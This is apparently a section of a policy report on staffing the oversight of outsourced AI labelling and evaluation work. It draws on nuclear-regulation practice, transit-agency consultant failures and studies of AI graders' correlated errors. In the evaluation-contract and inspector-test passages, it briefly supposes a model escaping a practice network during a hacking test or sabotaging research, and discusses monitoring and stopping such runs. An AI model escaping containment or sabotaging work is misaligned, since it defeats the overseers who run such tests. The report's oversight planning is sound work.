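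## How many people are needed, and with which skills

Spending on outside work is a poor guide to how many specialists a company or regulator needs to check it, so a fixed rule such as one reviewer per million dollars is unreliable. A buyer that inspects 149 labels from each batch, enough to catch most batches with 2% errors, does the same work for a batch of 5,000 labels as for one of 50,000 that costs ten times as much. A test that lets a model attack practice machines may cost little but still need a security engineer on call all night.

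British nuclear operators have to justify the number of people they need in each role. Under ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025), each operator keeps a "nuclear baseline," a record of all roles that could affect safety and the competent people needed to fill them. ONR's *LC36* (2021), a guide for its inspectors, warns against presuming that the existing organisation is the right size. An AI company can do the same by listing its oversight tasks and estimating the hours each takes.

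### Counting the hours

For checking labels, the estimate is

reviewers = (batches per week × items inspected per batch × minutes per item) / (60 × productive hours per week)

Reviewing 149 items from each of ten weekly batches, at five minutes per item, takes about 124 hours a week. This requires roughly four reviewers if each has 30 productive hours a week.

The 30 hours allow for what the nuclear industry calls a utilisation factor, the share of time left after leave, sickness and training. Someone who works 40 hours a week for 43 weeks averages 33 hours a week over the full year, and meetings can easily take another three. Four reviewers together would still be about four hours short each week, or more than 200 hours a year, so the company should hire a fifth or inspect slightly less.

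If the items were medical answers that each took a doctor 45 minutes to check, the same plan would need about 1,118 hours a week, or 37 doctors. Few companies could hire that many, so the plan would have to change.

| Change | Reviewers | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect 59 items per batch | 15 doctors | It reliably catches batches with 5% errors but misses many with 2% |
| Order four batches a week | 15 doctors | More than half of the data |
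| Have doctors spend 10 minutes on the drug doses and generalists 5 minutes on the rest | 8 doctors, 4 generalists | Mistakes outside the doses that only a doctor would notice |
| Draw one sample of 149 from all ten batches | 4 doctors | One batch with 2% errors among nine perfect ones would pass three times in four |

Drawing one sample across all ten batches saves work, and it is reasonable if the same people produced them all under the same guideline. If each batch came from a different team, the company would be averaging good work with bad. Someone who knows how the vendor organises the work has to decide whether one sample is enough.

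The result depends heavily on the minutes per item, which are a guess until somebody times the work. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), a guide by British operators, suggests that established organisations use evidence such as workload, overtime and backlogs. New organisations can start with figures from similar sites and work out the rest from first principles. A new AI team could start with times from its own pilot and replace them after a month with times from the actual work.

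### Adding a small evaluation contract

Suppose the company also pays an outside firm to spend a week testing whether a new model can break into practice networks. The hours below are illustrative, and each task is assigned to a named person.

| Task | Person | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which results would delay the release, and write the specification | Ruth, evaluation scientist | 30 |
| Compare offers and agree the terms on notification and publication | David, contract manager | 20 |
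| Confirm that nothing in the exercise can reach the internet | Elena, security engineer | 25 |
| Read 40 transcripts at 45 minutes each | Tom, hacking specialist | 30 |
| Recalculate the scores and their uncertainty | Ruth | 15 |
| Accept the report or send it back | Maria, head of model safety | 5 |

The total for one contract is 125 hours, about four weeks of one person's work. Six such contracts a year would take 750 hours, or roughly half a full-time post. They would still need five people, because nobody has all the skills, and a single half-time generalist would lack most of them.

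Naming a person for each role matters because a company can employ the right person and never give them the job, as happened at Anthropic before the incidents at Irregular. ONR lets one person hold several roles, provided they have time for all of them and never both carry out and oversee the same activity. By that rule, Tom should not check an exercise he designed, and Maria should not be the manager who promised the launch date.

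The table leaves out night shifts. Keeping someone on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes 5.6 people at 30 hours each, more than everything else in the contract requires. A large lab probably has a security team that works nights, and Elena can brief it on the exercise and make sure it has permission to stop the run. A small company could have the tester pause the model whenever the staff go home.

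### Five skills

Subject knowledge is the hardest skill to share across projects, since a virologist is little help with a legal rubric. If a company needs a virologist for only a few weeks a year, it can hire one by the day, as long as someone on staff can judge the result.

Skills in measurement and statistics carry over much better from one contract to another. The person who works out how many labels to inspect can also tell Maria whether the new model's score is really higher than the old one's. A company with several vendors can therefore use one good statistician for all of them, as long as that person reads some of the raw material as well as the spreadsheets.

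The evaluation team can usually borrow security engineers from the department that protects the company's systems. It should book their time in advance, because that department will stop work on an evaluation as soon as someone attacks the company. The purchasing office can provide a contract manager, if that person drafts the terms with the technical staff.

The last skill depends partly on rank. Someone must have the authority to refuse a batch of labeled data that the training team is waiting for, or an evaluation report that would let the company launch. No consultant can supply this authority, and a junior employee may have it on paper but not dare to use it. Directors can check whether the person is able to use it by asking when they last refused something and what happened next.

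Embedded contractors can fill some of the other roles. IFP's *Put Transit Staff in Charge of Their Own Projects*, a proposal from an American think tank, says that consultants embedded in transit agencies sometimes cost two or three times as much as employees for the same labour. At twice the price, a contractor is cheaper only if the company needs the skill for less than half the year, and at three times the price, for less than a third. On those figures, a company would employ a statistician it needs for 40 weeks a year and contract a virologist it needs for eight.

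The choice between employees and outside staff depends on the risk of sudden departures as well as on price. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum advises operators to keep the ratio of employees to outside staff under review, and warns that several people on loan may leave at once. An AI company that gets half its reviewers from one agency could lose them all in a week if the agency withdrew them.

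A company could lose all its expertise in a subject when one person resigns. The forum calls someone who alone holds a technical skill a "singleton." Suppose a company has one specialist in each of five subjects, and each has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year. The chance that at least one leaves is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. With two specialists in each subject, the chance of losing both in any subject falls to about 11%, provided they decide independently. That chance would be higher if a rival hired whole teams.

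The second person doesn't have to be another full-time specialist. A chemist who helps the company's only virologist run each test could keep the work going for a few months if the virologist were away. ONR expects a formal risk assessment when someone in a safety role will be away for more than four weeks. An AI company could at least decide in advance which tests it would postpone during such an absence.

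### What happened at transit agencies

Some of the best evidence on relying on consultants comes from agencies that build railways. The Transit Costs Project (2023) compared New York and Boston, where construction is very expensive, with cheaper places in Italy, Sweden and Turkey. When Boston's transit agency began extending its Green Line, the largest capital project in its history, it had not expanded its network since the 1980s. Only four to six full-time employees managed the project, and the agency hired consultants at every stage. The consultants studied plainly unworkable options, such as a tunnel under an existing rail corridor, and nobody at the agency could control them. Costs and scope grew so much that the first version of the project failed. The agency then hired a program manager, who built an internal team for that project alone.

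In New York, consultants largely designed the first phase of the Second Avenue Subway and managed its construction. Their contracts came to 21% of construction costs, compared with the usual 5–10% in France and about 10% in Italy and Istanbul. Consultants on French projects said that an agency needs ample staff of its own to manage consultants.

More staff would not necessarily have solved the problem. The researchers also found that Boston had 40–60% too many white-collar workers, which they blamed on general inefficiency and conflicts between agencies. Apparently, very few of the city's many employees could direct a consultant. An AI company could similarly employ fifty people to manage vendors without having anyone who can interpret a transcript.

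IFP proposes that at least 60% of the staff who manage a transit project should be in-house. The figure is based on what teams on low-cost projects say is typical, and IFP calls it anecdotal. It covers only the people who run the project, so for AI it would mean that at least six of every ten people directing and checking the vendors should be employees, however many annotators the vendors use. IFP also stresses that it matters which roles the employees hold. A team of six employees who process invoices and four consultants who judge the vendors' work would meet the target but still leave the oversight to outsiders.

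The need for in-house experts also depends on the job. An engineer in Los Angeles told the Transit Costs Project that outsourcing planning with little public oversight works well for a parking garage, because thousands exist and the risks are familiar, but badly for an urban railway. By the same reasoning, a lab needs less in-house expertise to buy routine transcriptions than to commission a first test of whether a model can sabotage research.

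This evidence supports keeping someone who can direct the consultants, but it doesn't show how many people an AI company should hire. The Transit Costs Project's *Understanding Transit Infrastructure Costs in American Cities* draws on hundreds of interviews but only five main cases, which differ in many ways besides in-house expertise. It estimates that procurement problems multiply New York's costs by 1.85, but that figure combines the effects of weak internal capacity, secrecy, too little competition and contractors' charges for taking on risk. The researchers also studied what agencies paid, but a cheap safety evaluation may still be wrong. Boston had time to start again with a better team because a railway takes years, but a lab that discovers the same problem during a three-week evaluation probably wouldn't have time to do so.

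Small regulators may be able to share experts, as Italian cities do for urban rail. Milan has built urban rail steadily since 1955 with its own engineering company, Metropolitana Milanese, which also works for other cities, including Naples, Genoa and Copenhagen. A country that commissions two AI evaluations a year can't keep five specialists busy, but several countries could share a public team that does this work every week. Each country would still need its own official who could decide what to do with the results.

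### The nuclear inspectors' tests

A buyer may have filled every post and still be unable to judge outside work. ONR tells its inspectors to check that the people in post can realistically do the job to the required standard. To test whether an operator is an intelligent customer, ONR also lists eight things the operator should be able to show for a piece of work it has bought. The table applies these eight things to an AI company with a biology red team and to a regulator that has commissioned a hacking test, since a regulator that hires a tester is also a buyer.

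| The buyer can show | Question for the AI company | Question for the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| How it judges when it needs outside expertise | Why couldn't its own biologists do this? | What did the developer's report leave unsettled? |
| Why the work matters to the safety argument | Which part of the release decision depends on it? | Which legal duty does it concern? |
| How it arrived at the specification | Who chose these scenarios, and which did they reject? | Which parts did the contractor write, and who checked them? |
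| How it assessed the technical quality of the offers | What was wrong with the losing ones? | Could officials rank them without seeing the prices? |
| Why the supplier suited this task | Has the team done this kind of laboratory work? | Does it also work for the developer? |
| How it monitored the work for danger | Who read transcripts during the test? | Who would have noticed the model leaving the practice network? |
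| How it judged the result | What would have made it reject the report? | Which scores did officials reproduce? |
| That it can lead the safety argument itself | Can its staff defend the release to a regulator? | Can an official defend the finding against the developer's experts? |

A director or auditor could pick a finished contract at random and ask the people who managed it these questions, without the supplier present. For example, the auditor might ask how the company chose its scenarios. "The supplier proposed fifty and they looked comprehensive" is a bad answer, even if the fifty were excellent. In a good answer, the staff might explain that they removed twelve because an older model had already solved them, and added one in which a novice sends the model a photograph of a failed experiment.

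People can rehearse good answers, so the auditor should also ask for the marked-up draft of the specification and the last piece of work the company refused. A company that has refused nothing in two years may have excellent suppliers, but more likely nobody has been checking their work. The eight tests are based on inspectors' experience of what capable operators can do, and a company could pass them all and still miss a bad result. A company that fails several should not rely on its own decision to accept the work.

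The last test may be the hardest for regulators, because the contractor may be working for someone else by the time the developer's experts dispute a finding. An official who worked with the contractor from the start could still defend the finding.

ONR also lists signs that an operator may be short of money for safety, such as vacancies that stay open, posts held by people who aren't yet fully qualified, late maintenance, and staff cuts without a matching cut in the work. People at an AI company would recognize most of them. Inspectors first check for another cause, such as a shortage of suitable candidates. A backlog of unread transcripts needs the same check, because the cause might be too few readers or one very slow tool.

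### Whether AI can do the reviewing

Having an AI model read the work is the obvious way to need fewer reviewers, and it already works well on some tasks. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026) used AI models to grade 570 students' computer vision exams that two people had also graded. The best model's average error was 1.64 points out of 35, while the two human graders differed from each other by an average of 2.61 points.

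The wording of the instructions strongly affected how accurately the models graded. When the researchers added a short passage telling the models to grade strictly, 14 of 17 open-weight models (which anyone can download) became useless, with average errors of at least 8 points. Further training on about 3,900 graded answers nearly removed the problem in five small models, but people had to grade those answers first. A company that changes its AI reviewer's instructions should therefore retest the reviewer on work that specialists have already graded.

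Good averages can also hide bad individual judgements. *BenGER* (2026) used AI to grade answers to German legal problems, and the AI's average score was within 0.01 points of the human reviewers'. It also applied a stricter test of whether the AI could replace a reviewer. Measured against one expert's grades, GPT-5.4-mini passed this test for human-written answers but failed it for AI-written ones. The result is only suggestive because the human sample was small, but it matters because labs mostly need to grade AI-written answers.

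*RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that AI graders were more lenient than experts on math answers that followed a plausible path or reached the right result. In two of its examples, the AI identified the student's main mistake but still gave too many points. A company can reduce this leniency with clearer scoring rules, but someone who knows the subject has to write them. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) warns that where human graders disagree among themselves, an AI can reproduce the overall spread of their marks without telling strong work from weak.

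Using several AI reviewers helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k reviewers' errors have an average correlation r, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.2 independent reviewers, and adding more models with the same correlation would never raise that number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent reviewers of the same ability would almost never all be wrong together. The panel was not meaningfully better than its best member.

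Even stronger models tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each chose the better answer 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent votes. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, their average accuracy fell to 71%, and a majority vote did slightly worse. Mixing frontier models with weaker open-weight ones made the votes more independent, but on the first set the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. Hossain and colleagues recommend finding the models' shared mistakes with a small set of trusted answers, which specialists have to supply.

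AI can still save many hours if people check the right part of its work. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI grader agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers to legal questions that had an official answer. Most of its errors were rejections of answers that people considered correct. It rejected 15% of those answers and passed about 3% of the ones people considered wrong.

If an AI reviewer did equally well on the 1,490 medical items, and 2% of them were wrong, it would flag about 248, which doctors could check in 186 hours. They should also check perhaps 60 of the items it passed, which would take another 45 hours. The company would then need about eight doctors instead of 37.

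The 60 items are meant to reveal blind spots, but one week's sample is too small to do that well. If the doctors find no mistakes among them, up to about 5% of the passed items could still be wrong. After ten weeks without a mistake, that upper limit falls to about 0.5%, provided the vendor, the guideline and the AI reviewer stay the same. The saving also depends on having reliable answers to compare with, which new expert-written questions often lack. If the vendor's workers secretly used a chatbot, the AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the chatbot and pass them.

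AI reviewers mainly reduce the time people spend reading, so they make little difference to the evaluation contract above, where reading transcripts takes 30 of the 125 hours. They also create some work, because someone has to maintain the trusted answers and retest the reviewer whenever its model changes. A company could reasonably hire eight doctors instead of 37, but if it hired none, it would have no way of knowing when the AI reviewer had stopped working.

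### Keeping people and their skills

Organizations also have to keep the skilled people they hire. *The People Behind Major Transit Projects*, a report by the think tank Eno based on interviews with dozens of people in the industry, looks at how transit agencies can recruit, train and keep project managers. In a presentation to California's Senate, Eno blamed the agencies' recruitment difficulties on higher private-sector salaries, a small supply of candidates and a lack of long-term careers. Frontier labs can afford the salaries but may have trouble offering long-term careers in these roles. If promotions go to people who build models, good evaluation scientists will ask to move into that work.

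If a lab pays the people who review outside work much less than its engineers, the best reviewers will transfer, and its least experienced staff will end up judging its most difficult purchases. To avoid this, the lab could pay both groups on the same scale and let reviewers move to model development and back. A regulator that can't match those salaries can at least offer its staff the chance to see several companies' models.

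Reviewing labels all week drives some people away. At five minutes per item, a reviewer with 30 productive hours checks 360 labels a week. Few people with other options will do that for years, and those who stay may stop paying attention. The company can vary the job by having reviewers spend part of the week writing guidelines or investigating why a batch failed, which also teaches them more about the vendor.

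When people do leave, the company loses much of what they know. Some nuclear operators record structured interviews with departing staff, according to the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum, but a short notice period may not leave enough time. An AI company should therefore record the reasons for its decisions as it makes them. If the only virologist rejects a scenario because it skips the hardest laboratory step, a two-sentence note will stop their successor from accepting the same scenario a year later. ONR also expects a formal handover when someone else takes responsibility for a contract.

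The forum suggests tracking figures that can warn of a problem early, such as the number of vacancies, the number of staff whose work no one else can cover, and the share of staff with less than a year or two in the role. Resignations and late or repeated work show a problem only after it has begun. In a five-person team these early figures change abruptly, so a manager will learn more by asking each person what the team could no longer do if they left.

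Skills can fade even if nobody leaves. IFP argues that when consultants do the work, agency staff lose the chance to develop the technical expertise that would give them standing to question the consultants' assumptions. The Transit Costs Project observed, by contrast, that continuous building in Milan and Istanbul preserved expertise. AI staff who only supervise will probably lose their skills faster, because knowledge of how to test models goes out of date quickly.

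The remedy is to reserve staff time for hands-on work. An evaluation scientist could run one small test from start to finish every few months, and a label reviewer could label a hundred new items without seeing the vendor's answers. If the reviewers in the first example spend 6 of their 30 productive hours this way, the 124 hours of checking take a little over five people instead of four. The extra post is easy to cut because nothing goes wrong at first. The company can check for a decline by planting mistakes in finished batches every few months and recording how many the reviewers catch.
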